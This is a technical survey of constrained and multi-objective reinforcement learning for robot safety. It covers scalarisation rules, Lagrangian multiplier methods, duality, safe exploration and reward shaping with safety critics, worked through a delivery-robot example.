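Suppose the designer judges each run by the utility return − cost², without discounting. At a junction, the robot can take a main road, which adds 3 to its return and 1 to its cost, or a side street, which adds 1 to its return and nothing to its cost. The side street therefore always adds 1 to utility. If the robot has had no near-collisions so far, the main road adds 3 − 1 = 2 and is the better choice. If it has already had three, the main road would raise the squared cost from 9 to 16 and add 3 − 7 = −4, so the side street is better. The junction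 looks the same in both cases, so a critic whose only input is the junction can't rank the two actions correctly in both. With the weighted sum return − λ·cost, the main road adds 3 − λ and the side street adds 1, regardless of what happened earlier.

One remedy is to give the critic more information. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes methods that choose the action with the best value of f(reward so far + expected future reward), where f is the non-linear rule. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive a version of the critic's equation that includes the time and the reward accumulated so far. This makes the problem larger, because the algorithm has to learn what to do for each combination of state, time and accumulated reward.

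When a rule applies to an average over many runs, an agent can choose badly even if it knows what has happened so far in its own run. *A Demonstration of Issues* examines this with a threshold on one objective. In a simplified version of its delivery example, a robot must be as quick as possible while keeping at least 85 percent of trips free of near-collisions. Each trip has two legs, and on each leg the fast lane is safe 90 percent of the time and the slow lane is always safe. The first leg takes 5 minutes in the fast lane and 15 in the slow lane, and the second takes 5 or 8. The best policy is to go fast and then slow, which takes 13 minutes and is safe on 90 percent of trips. But a robot that has finished the first leg safely will go fast on the second, because the fast lane meets the threshold from that point on. It can then keep the overall figure above 85 percent only by going slow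 on the first leg, which makes the trip 20 minutes. To choose correctly on the second leg, the robot would need to take into account the other trips that had already gone wrong on the first.

Several recent methods get around the difficulty by turning a non-linear rule into a series of weighted sums. The lowest of several scores equals the smallest weighted average that any choice of weights can produce:

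min_k J_k = min_w Σ_k w_k J_k, where each w_k ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1

An algorithm can therefore alternate between improving the policy for the current weights, which is an ordinary learning problem, and moving weight towards the objective that is doing worst. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* uses the same idea for the Chebyshev rule and also trains one helper policy per objective to estimate the ideal values. With finitely many states and actions, the number of episodes needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes.

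On the delivery routes, the weights in this process would settle near the point where A and C tie, and the policy would switch between them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* handles this by returning a mixture of all the policies from training, while Park and colleagues add an entropy bonus. Luo and Pappas show that, for scores averaged per step, if the rule improves whenever any objective improves, the best policy is Pareto optimal and mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, which means at most two for reward and cost.

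Park and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulation of a large building's heating and cooling, with a limit of 180 on power use. They divided the floors into bottom, middle and top groups and tried to make the least comfortable group as comfortable as possible.

| Method | Power use | Comfort of worst-off group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average comfort, with limit | 171.4 | 620.9 |
| Worst-off comfort, with limit (Park and colleagues) | 178.7 | 639.8 |
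| Average comfort, no limit | 203.7 | 641.5 |
| Worst-off comfort, no limit (Gaussian smoothing) | 202.1 | 653.6 |

Their policy is only about 3 percent better for the worst-off group than the other policy that respects the limit, and some of this gain may come from using more of the permitted power. The evidence is clearer for a walking robot, where the algorithm achieved a worst score of 92.2 at an energy cost of 28.3, compared with 83.0 at 47.8 for the method based on averages. Both sets of figures are means over five training runs.

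*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the weighted Chebyshev rule with an actor-critic method. The method seeks Pareto-stationary policies, meaning that no small change in the parameters improves every objective at once. Pareto stationarity is a weaker goal than Pareto optimality but a more realistic one for neural networks.

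### Weights in deep reinforcement learning

Early deep methods trained a separate network for each weight. In 2016, Mossalam and colleagues chose each new weight where policies they had already found were tied, because a new policy could bring the largest improvement there. On the delivery routes, this search would start with λ = 0 and a very large λ, which give routes C and A. It would then try λ = 1.5, find nothing better and stop.

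In 2019, Abels and colleagues gave the weights to a single network as an extra input, so that it could handle many preferences. That same year, Yang and colleagues added an update that uses what the network has learned under one set of weights to improve its estimates for others.

Lu and colleagues compared their entropy-based method with two older methods on four simulated robots, with five training runs per method and ten random sets of weights at each test. Their method earned the highest average weighted return on all four robots. The older methods were designed for a finite list of actions and had to choose among five values for each joint, which may explain part of the gap. But a version of Yang and colleagues' method with continuous actions was also much less consistent between runs than Lu and colleagues' method. On the hopper, larger entropy bonuses made learning faster and steadier,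 but the final return fell at α = 0.8. All the weights were fairly close to equal, so the tests give little evidence of how well the method works for users who care almost entirely about one objective, such as safety.

Park and colleagues list further methods in this line up to 2025. The weighted sum is still the standard choice. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), for instance, considers only linear weights, on the grounds that they recover the whole front when it is convex. Non-linear rules have mostly appeared in methods that train one policy for one fixed rule. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend these rules to sets of policies with welfare functions, which reward balance between objectives. Such rules are still needed even when a network accepts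 any linear weights because, as Park and colleagues point out, it is unclear which weights would produce the max-min policy.

### Can one reward express the goal?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their reward is a single number at each step, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

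Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. They argue that weighted sums can't find solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, and that an agent that has received only a merged reward has no basis for adapting when priorities change. They also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain demands an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours.

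The argument about dents applies to deterministic or restricted policies, but Lu and colleagues later proved that it fails for unrestricted stochastic policies. The biological argument is weak, because a single reward could depend on the animal's state and give more weight to food as hunger grows.

The argument about lexicographic orders is correct for the order as a whole, but a large enough λ often selects the same policy. Any λ above 1.5 selects route A, which is also the safety-first choice. However, nobody can fix a sufficient λ in advance. If a new route had a return of 10 and a cost of only 0.01, λ would have to exceed 600 to select A.

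In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. They prove that one reward per step can express the goal exactly when these preferences meet five axioms. The reward can depend only on the latest step, but the discount factor can vary from step to step. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between any two options, and transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Common safety goals can conflict with the other three axioms.

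Continuity requires that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Strict safety-first preferences violate this. For example, they rank a return of 10 with no near-collision above a return of 4 with none, and rank both above a return of 10 with one near-collision. A gamble between the best and the worst of these is worse than the middle option if it carries any chance of a near-collision and better if it carries none, so no gamble is exactly as good as the middle option.

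Independence requires that a preference between two options hold when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. A limit on average cost violates this requirement. If the limit is 1, route A is acceptable and route C is not, so the designer prefers A. Each route can then be mixed with A, with probability 1/4 on the original route and 3/4 on A. The mixture of A with itself is still A, but the mixture of C with A has an average reward of 5.5 and an average cost of 1. This mixture meets the limit and has a higher average reward than A, so the designer now prefers it to A.

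The last axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same first step to two futures only scale the strength of the preference between them. The utility return − cost² satisfies the other four axioms but violates this one, because three earlier near-collisions can reverse the choice between the main road and the side street. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward still exists in such cases, but it has to depend on the whole history. Here the only relevant history is the number of earlier near-collisions, so adding a counter to the state is enough. Penalties of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the first four near-collisions then add up to 16, the square of 4.

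In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), Skalse and Abate derived conditions under which a single reward that depends only on the current step can express each of these kinds of task, and found that it can't express most of these tasks. This is compatible with the example of the counter, which works by changing what the current state includes. A counter would not help with the average cost limit, because that limit depends on what happens in other runs.

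Keeping the two numbers separate also has practical advantages. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, argue for using several objectives in AI safety, so that each limits the excesses of the others. One commenter objected that once a rule has merged the objectives, the agent has a single, more complicated one, but added that keeping them separate lets people inspect each one and change the rule while the agent is running. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to put the objectives on comparable scales, and that having more of them may make the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

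## Letting a cost limit set the weight

A designer who doesn't know what λ should be may still know how much safety cost is acceptable. Lagrangian training starts from that cost limit, d, and adjusts λ until the policy meets it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often the most practical way to train a policy under constraints.

### The min-max problem

The method combines return, cost and limit in one function, the Lagrangian:

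L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L also has the highest weighted sum J_r − λJ_c. What is new is the way λ gets its value. Lagrangian training solves

min_{λ ≥ 0} max_π L(π, λ)

For any policy that meets the cost limit, J_c − d is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the policy's return. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the return of any policy within the limit. Each λ gives a different bound, and minimising over λ finds the lowest one.

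### Learning at different speeds

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, turned this into an actor-critic algorithm, RCPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm replaces each reward with r_t − λc_t.
2. The critic learns to predict the discounted sum of these penalised rewards.
3. The policy moves in the direction that raises the weighted sum: θ ← θ + η_θ ∇(J_r − λJ_c).
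4. The multiplier moves with the excess cost: λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_c − d)).

The critic learns fastest, the policy (with step size η_θ) more slowly, and λ (with step size η_λ) slowest, so that the policy has roughly settled for the current λ before λ changes. The convergence proof requires the ratio η_λ/η_θ to shrink to zero. It also assumes that any policy whose safety cost can't be lowered by a small parameter change already meets the limit. Under these conditions RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit, though not necessarily the one with the highest return.

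Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots, with a 25 percent limit on average motor torque to reduce wear. They compared it with ordinary training at fixed values of λ. Each entry below gives torque, then return.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
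| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A weight of 0.1 kept four of the robots within the limit but not the swimmer or the humanoid, and it left the half-cheetah with no return. RCPO kept three of the six within the limit and finished slightly over it on the other three. It did badly on the walker, which met the limit with no penalty and had more than five times the return it had with RCPO. The only other fixed weight in the comparison was 0.00001, so a finer search might have found weights that did as well as RCPO on the other robots too.

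### The four routes with a limit of 1

Suppose the town allows the delivery robot an expected cost of 1. The Lagrangian for three of the routes is as follows (route D is always below B when λ is positive):

| λ | A | B | C | Route chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 5.4 | 5 | 5.8 | C |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | A or C |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 5 | 5.2 | A |

At λ = 1.4 the robot takes route C, which has four times the permitted cost. At λ = 1.6 it takes route A, which has no cost and a reward of only 4. At λ = 1.5 the two routes score equally.

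The highest entry in each row is the ceiling for that λ. The lowest ceiling is 5.5, at λ = 1.5, which is the dual value of the problem. The primal value is the highest return the robot can earn within the limit. If the robot may randomise, it takes C a quarter of the time and A otherwise, which earns 5.5 at a cost of 1. The two values are equal, so the duality gap is zero. If the robot must commit to one route, its best choice is B, with a return of 5, and the gap is 0.5.

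The solution λ = 1.5 also means that raising the cost limit by a small amount raises the best return by 1.5 times that amount.

### When the gap is zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the primal and dual values are equal if rewards and costs are bounded, training can choose any stochastic policy, and some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. A limit of zero fails the last condition because cost can't be negative.

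Their proof uses the curve of best return against cost limit. Because the achievable scores form a convex set, for any two limits there is a policy that scores halfway between the two best policies. The best return at the halfway limit is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, so the curve is concave. At each point on a concave curve, there is a straight line that touches the curve and never goes below it. The slope of that line at the given limit is the λ that solves the problem.

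A neural network can't represent every policy, so a duality gap may return. Paternain and colleagues show that this gap is small if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a small error ε in every state. Their bound on it grows with ε / (1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that most networks in use are too restricted to meet this condition.

The result also requires a single, known set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which one transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy must do well in the worst case. The duality gap is zero if the range is a single value and positive otherwise. This is probably because the policy that reproduces a mixture of two others depends on the transition probabilities,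 so there may be no single policy that reproduces the mixture under all of them.

### Why training still oscillates

A zero gap guarantees that the right λ exists, but not that training settles there or that the policy at that λ is the right one. Suppose the robot always finds the best route for the current λ, and the multiplier moves by 0.1 times the excess cost. Starting from λ = 1.45, the robot takes route C, and the excess cost of 3 pushes λ up to 1.75. It then takes route A three times, and λ falls by 0.1 each time until it is back at 1.45, so the cycle repeats forever.

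Over each cycle the robot takes C once in four rounds, which is exactly the best mixture. But if training stops at any one round, the robot keeps that round's route, which either breaks the limit or earns less return than the limit allows. A smaller step size narrows the swings in λ, but the policy still jumps between A and C.

With neural networks the swings are worse, because the policy responds late. The multiplier λ is a running total of past excess cost, so it grows for as long as cost is above the limit and peaks only when cost has come back down to it. By then the penalty is too strong, and cost falls well below the limit before λ has time to shrink. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) identified this quarter-cycle lag as typical of integral control.

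The way λ is initialised and updated can also cause problems. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, warns that a large starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, while a small one can lead to violations. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that frequent updates to λ caused overshoot when costs were estimated from data collected by older versions of the policy. Waiting for fresh data avoids this but slows learning.

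If a critic predicts r − λc, a large change in λ makes all its predictions wrong, and relearning them is slow (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*). With separate critics for reward and cost, the algorithm can combine the two predictions using the current λ.

Large multipliers can also destabilise learning by inflating the numbers the policy learns from. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, met this when they reversed the usual problem, setting a floor on return and minimising cost. Their remedy was to turn the weights into shares that add up to 1. For a limit on cost, the same idea gives

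(J_r − λ(J_c − d)) / (1 + λ)

which has the same best policy for each λ but stays bounded as λ grows.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) plots the return and cost of policies trained at many fixed values of λ. These "λ-profiles" show that performance is highly sensitive to λ and that no general rule predicts the best value. Automatic updates matched the best fixed λ and sometimes beat it, even though they oscillated.

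### Damping the swings

*Responsive Safety* borrows its remedy from engineering. A PID controller adds two terms to the running total. With e_k = J_c − d for the excess cost at update k, the multiplier is

λ_k = max(0, K_P e_k + K_I (e_1 + … + e_k) + K_D (e_k − e_{k−1}))

The first term responds to the current excess and falls to zero when the excess does. The last term responds to the trend, so λ starts to rise while cost is still climbing towards the limit. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term.

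If the limit is tight and the first policies are very unsafe, the running total can still grow too fast. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average of past excess. The formula has a drawback. Once the policy stays exactly at the limit, the average and λ both decay to zero, whereas a running total can stay at 1.5 indefinitely. To keep λ above zero, the policy has to stay a little over the limit.

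The evidence for PID control is mixed. Spoor and colleagues found that it reduced oscillation but needed careful tuning to improve results consistently. On the Car Goal navigation task, *Sauté RL* reports an average safety cost of 13.7 during training with PID control and 16.7 without it. The worst one percent of episodes had safety costs of at least 83 with PID control and 64 without. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state, cut the average to 0.2 while task return fell only from 2.91 to 2.81.

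Another approach accepts the cycling and averages over the policies it produces. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues) treats training as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the weights. The algorithm returns a mixture of policies and draws one at the start of each episode. For the delivery robot, this would recover the best mixture of A and C, but it requires storing all the policies.

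*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds λ to the state. One policy learns what to do at every value of λ, and λ keeps changing after training ends. The delivery robot would then keep taking C one day in four, as in the cycle above, and meet the limit on average without anyone having to pick a final route.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to the Lagrangian being linear in λ. For any fixed policy, the λ that minimises L is zero if the policy's cost is below the limit and as large as possible if it is above. They change the objective so that the best λ varies gradually, and find it with a short numerical search at each update. On the HASARD benchmark, their policies met the average cost budget in all six settings, and in several they had higher reward and lower cost than the human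 baseline.

### Correcting by the steepness of the cost

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the ordinary multiplier and add a temporary correction whenever the policy is over the limit. The size of the correction depends on how sharply cost responds to the policy's parameters. If cost is J_c − d above the limit and its slope has length ‖∇J_c‖, the shortest step back to the limit has length of about

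(J_c − d) / ‖∇J_c‖

CSPO aims to remove a fraction κ of the excess, which amounts to using the multiplier

λ_eff = λ + κ max(0, J_c − d) / ‖∇J_c‖²

Suppose the policy exceeds the cost limit by 2. The correction adds 0.125κ to λ where the slope is 4, and 8κ where the slope is 0.5. It is smaller on steep parts of the cost surface, where a large correction would overshoot, and larger on flat parts. The correction disappears once the policy meets the limit, so the candidate solutions of the constrained problem stay the same.

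Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each and a cost limit of 25. The table gives return, then cost, for three tasks. PPO-Lagrangian uses the plain multiplier update, and APPO adds a penalty on squared excess cost that does not use the slope.

| Method | Ant (speed limit) | Half-cheetah (speed limit) | Point Goal (navigation) |
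| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSPO | 3,232, 24.5 | 2,008, 15.5 | 23.8, 23.7 |
| APPO | 2,961, 24.5 | 1,771, 23.1 | 23.1, 24.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134, 24.3 | 1,841, 24.6 | 21.8, 22.0 |
| PPO with PID control | 3,190, 25.3 | 2,798, 24.2 | 6.4, 25.1 |

CSPO had the highest return of any method within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On the half-cheetah it was well behind PID control, and FOCOPS did better than both, with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. The comparison with APPO is the best test of whether the slope matters. CSPO was clearly ahead on the ant, but on Point Goal the uncertainty ranges overlap. Belouadah and colleagues set κ to 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks. They note that estimates of the slope become noisy when costs are rare, which is common in safety problems.

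### Is a limit easier to choose than a preference?

Researchers who treat safety as an objective complain that limits are hard to set and rule out policies that people might want. Honari, Soufi Enayati and Ghafarian Tamizi (2024), in *Meta Sac-lag*, argue that limits need fine-tuning and that imprecise ones can lead to poor policies. Those who favour limits answer that a preference does not guarantee any particular level of safety. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, and Bohez and colleagues find it easier to specify a minimum speed or a maximum energy use than a coefficient.

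On the delivery routes, a mistake in the limit does less damage than a mistake in the weight. If the designer sets the limit at 1.2 instead of 1, the best mixture has a cost of 1.2 and a return of 5.8. If the designer sets λ at 1.4 instead of 1.6, the cost jumps from 0 to 4. But unlike a fixed weight, a limit can leave the problem with no solution. If the town closed route A and the robot still had to deliver, the lowest possible cost would be 1. Under a limit of 0.5, λ would then keep growing, and the robot would minimise cost with almost no regard for return.

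The complaint that a cost limit rules out policies is fair when applied to the final choice, since a single run with a limit of 1 would never reveal a route with a cost of 1.01 and a return of 50. Bohez and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the limit to the network as an input, so that one policy covers a range of limits, and LP3, a multi-objective method, learns preferences alongside the policy. The complaint is weaker when applied to the search. Some methods keep each update within the limit and so need a safe starting policy, but Lagrangian training can pass through unsafe policies before reaching a safe one.

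The torque experiment shows that the constraint side is right about preferences, since the same λ of 0.1 satisfied the limit on some robots and not on others. However, the constraint guarantees the limit only for a solution of the constrained problem, which training may not reach. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 26.8 on one navigation task and 30.5 on the swimmer, against a limit of 25. Designers still have to measure the trained policy's cost, whichever approach they use.

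Paternain and colleagues show that, for unrestricted stochastic policies, cost limits and weights give the same Pareto front. The dispute is therefore mostly about which number people can choose sensibly. A regulator's maximum accident rate is already a limit. If nobody has such a figure, looking at a range of trade-offs first is more useful than guessing a limit.

### Preferences within a safe set

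In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Li and colleagues put limits on the costs and use preferences only to balance several rewards, such as speed and energy saving. A policy is safe Pareto optimal if it meets every limit and no other policy that meets them dominates it on rewards alone.

Li and colleagues say that removing the unsafe policies from the ordinary Pareto front does not generally give the safe Pareto optimal ones. Whether it does depends on whether cost counts in the dominance test. In the routes example cost does count, and the best mixture within the limit lies on the front. If return were the only objective, route C would dominate everything else and the front would contain only C. Removing C would then leave no policies, because C exceeds the cost limit of 1.

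If cost counts as an objective, the front is the line from A to C, and removing the unsafe part leaves the segment from (4, 0) to (5.5, 1). A second dominance test on return alone then leaves (5.5, 1), which is the right answer. Filtering works in general if the front includes every cost that has a limit, because any policy that dominates a safe policy on rewards and costs together has costs at least as low, and so is safe too. However, this requires computing a larger front, much of it unsafe.

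### Staying within the limit during learning

In Lagrangian training, policies usually exceed the cost limit many times before they meet it. Li and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by starting from a policy known to be safe and that policy's cost. For a self-driving car, that policy might be a cautious rule-based controller.

After each episode the algorithm estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from the data so far, with a margin of error for each. It assumes that rewards are at the top of their margins, which encourages it to try actions it knows little about, and uses them to propose a new policy. It then works out the highest cost U that the proposed policy could have, given the margins on costs and transitions. If U is above the limit, the algorithm runs the known safe policy, with cost c_safe, with probability

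p = (U − d) / (U − c_safe)

and the proposed policy otherwise. This keeps the expected cost at or below d even if U is the true cost.

Suppose route A is the known safe policy and the robot is trying route C, whose true cost is 4. If the early data only give an upper bound of U = 8 on C's cost, then p = 7/8 and the true expected cost is 4/8 = 0.5. As the data improve and U falls to 4, p falls to 3/4 and the expected cost rises to the limit of 1, so the robot reaches the best mixture without ever exceeding the limit.

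Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limits. Alongside the main policy, the algorithm runs one extra policy per objective, under the same safeguard, to estimate the best value a safe policy can reach for that objective. The smooth Chebyshev rule needs these values. At the end, the algorithm averages the occupancy measures of all the main policies it has run and returns a single policy that produces this average, which avoids storing a mixture of policies. A second version explores once without any preference and can then compute a policy for any preference chosen later.

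As in most such guarantees, "zero violation" refers to expected cost, which here is averaged partly over the random draw between the two policies. This also applies to the limits on single time steps that Li and colleagues cover.

The shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes. The constant in front is large and grows with 1/(d − c_safe)², so learning is very slow when the known safe policy only just meets the limit. For a problem with 100 states, four actions, ten steps per episode, a limit of 1 and a safe policy with zero cost, the bound is uninformative until T passes about 4 × 10¹⁴, ignoring logarithms and unknown constants. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, but Li and colleagues report no experiments to show how pessimistic this one is. The method also requires a finite set of states and actions.

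The algorithm can also work with less prior knowledge. If a safe policy is known but its cost isn't, the algorithm first runs that policy until it has a good enough estimate of the cost, and it still guarantees zero violation. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm has to find one by trial and error and may break the limits in the process. The total violation then stays below a fixed amount however long training continues, but all of it occurs in the first phase of learning.

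## Shaping the reward with a safety critic

Honari and colleagues proposed Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning (SORL), which treats return and safety as two objectives and needs no cost limit. It merges the objectives through reward shaping, changing the reward at every step according to the estimated risk of failure. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm then trains on the changed reward.

### From a failure flag to a safety critic

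SORL's safety cost only flags failures, so subtracting λc_t from the reward would change only the reward at the last step of a failed run. If a robot falls at step 200, the stumble at step 195 that caused the fall gets no penalty. The reward critic can still learn that stumbles lead to falls, because it predicts future rewards, but this information has to propagate back one step at a time from the rare steps on which a robot falls.

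A safety critic supplies a signal that rises before the failure. It estimates

Q_safe(s, a) = E[ γ_safe^T ]

where T is the number of steps until the first failure, and a run without a failure counts as zero. The discount factor γ_safe is separate from the γ used for reward. Honari (2024), in *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis with a fuller account of SORL, sets it to 0.5 on one task and 0.6 on the rest. At 0.6, an action that is certain to cause a failure on the next step has a Q_safe of 0.6. If the failure is five steps away the value is 0.08, and at ten steps it is 0.006, so the warning covers only the last few steps.

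If every run stops at random with probability 0.4 after each step, the discounted value Q_safe is also the probability that a failure occurs before the run stops. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses the same interpretation for the opposite quantity, the probability of staying safe until the run stops.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, describe how to train such a critic. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, training moves Q_safe(s, a) towards the target

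c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ_safe Q_safe(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's next action. In a failed state the target is 1. In any other state it is γ_safe times the estimate for the next step, so the estimated risk spreads backwards from the failures.

Srinivasan and colleagues warn that training data from early, unsafe policies make the critic overestimate risk, since even a safe action gets a high risk estimate if unsafe ones followed it. Their method, SQRL, rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold and trains the critic on runs collected under this filter. SQRL begins training in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator.

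SORL has neither the filter nor the practice phase, so its critic has to learn from failures in the task itself. It trains two safety critics and uses the higher of their estimates. It also stores a second copy of every failed step so that rare failures come up more often in training.

### The shaped reward

SORL multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the risk:

r̃ = (1 − κQ_safe) r if r ≥ 0

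r̃ = κQ_safe r if r < 0

The constant κ sets how much the risk counts. (Honari and colleagues write it as λ, and it has no connection with the κ in CSPO.) With κ = 1 and γ_safe = 0.6, the factors work out as follows:

| Steps until certain failure | Q_safe | A reward of +1 becomes | A reward of −1 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No failure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.36 |
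| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Negative rewards need their own rule because the factor 1 − κQ_safe would shrink them as danger grew. The two rules also fit into a single formula, which Honari uses in a later version of the algorithm:

r̃ = max(r, 0) − κQ_safe |r|

SORL sets any negative reward to zero, then subtracts a penalty proportional to both the risk and the magnitude of the original reward. A step whose original reward is zero therefore receives no penalty, however dangerous it is.

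### How large the terminal penalty must be

When the robot fails, SORL replaces the reward with −C. The size of C comes from Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They call a state irrecoverable if the robot has not yet failed but no action can prevent failure, as when a car is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. They assume that failure always follows an irrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps, H*. For the car, H* is roughly its stopping time.

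The penalty has to make every safe action worth more than every unsafe one, where an unsafe action leads to a failed or irrecoverable state. At best, an unsafe action earns the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps and then −C on every step for ever. At worst, a safe action earns the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. The safe action is always better if

r_min / (1 − γ) > [ r_max (1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H* ] / (1 − γ)

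which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

For rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, γ^H* is 0.904 and C must exceed 2/0.904 − 1, or about 1.21. The bound grows with the horizon, to about 4.5 for H* = 100 and about 303 for H* = 500, because later penalties are discounted more heavily.

The calculation applies the penalty of 1.21 on every step after the failure, which adds up to 1.21/0.01 = 121. Thomas and colleagues build this total into their critic's target. SORL's published algorithm instead stores a single reward of −C and ends the episode. If its reward critic then values the future at zero, as critics usually do after a final step, the whole penalty is only 1.21. A robot that expected a reward of −1 on each of the next ten steps would then do better by failing at once.

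Thomas and colleagues tested the penalty in an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's motion and uses it to predict ten steps ahead. On four simulated robots, the algorithm achieved similar or higher returns than several model-free methods, which learn without such a model, and had a fraction of their failures. Raising C reduced failures but slowed learning.

The bound assumes that each action has one certain result. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics, in which an action counts as safe if the chance of failure can be kept below p. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula requires qγ^H to be greater than p, but they also say that q can't exceed p. If rewards can be positive or negative, no penalty then meets the condition. This is because a "safe" action can still fail with a probability just under p, so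 a larger penalty lowers the value of both kinds of action.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid the threshold by calling a policy safe if it makes the chance of failure as low as possible. For tasks without discounting, they prove that this holds for every optimal policy once the penalty exceeds

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

Here D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish, and K measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe finish. K is 1 when actions have deterministic results and approaches 0 as the results become more random. With rewards between −1 and 1 and D = 10, the penalty must exceed 20 if K is 1 and 40 if K is 0.5. D and K are hard to measure, so the algorithm instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest values that the reward critic has predicted so far.

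### The safety theorem

Honari and colleagues adapt the argument for C to the shaped reward. An unsafe action again leads to failure within H* steps. In that time Q_safe is at least γ_safe^(H*−t) at step t, so SORL reduces the rewards on the way to the failure. Call the most that an unsafe action can earn R_unsafe. A safe action earns at least r_min on every step, multiplied by at most κγ_safe, since Q_safe can't exceed γ_safe in a state that has not failed. The difference between the safe minimum and the unsafe maximum is

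Δ = κγ_safe r_min / (1 − γ) − R_unsafe

If Δ is positive, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one, and the best policy for the shaped reward takes only safe actions.

For rewards between −1 and 1, with γ = 0.99, γ_safe = 0.6, H* = 10 and C at its bound, the safe minimum is −60κ and the unsafe maximum is about −100 − 1.4κ. This gives

Δ ≈ 100 − 58.6κ

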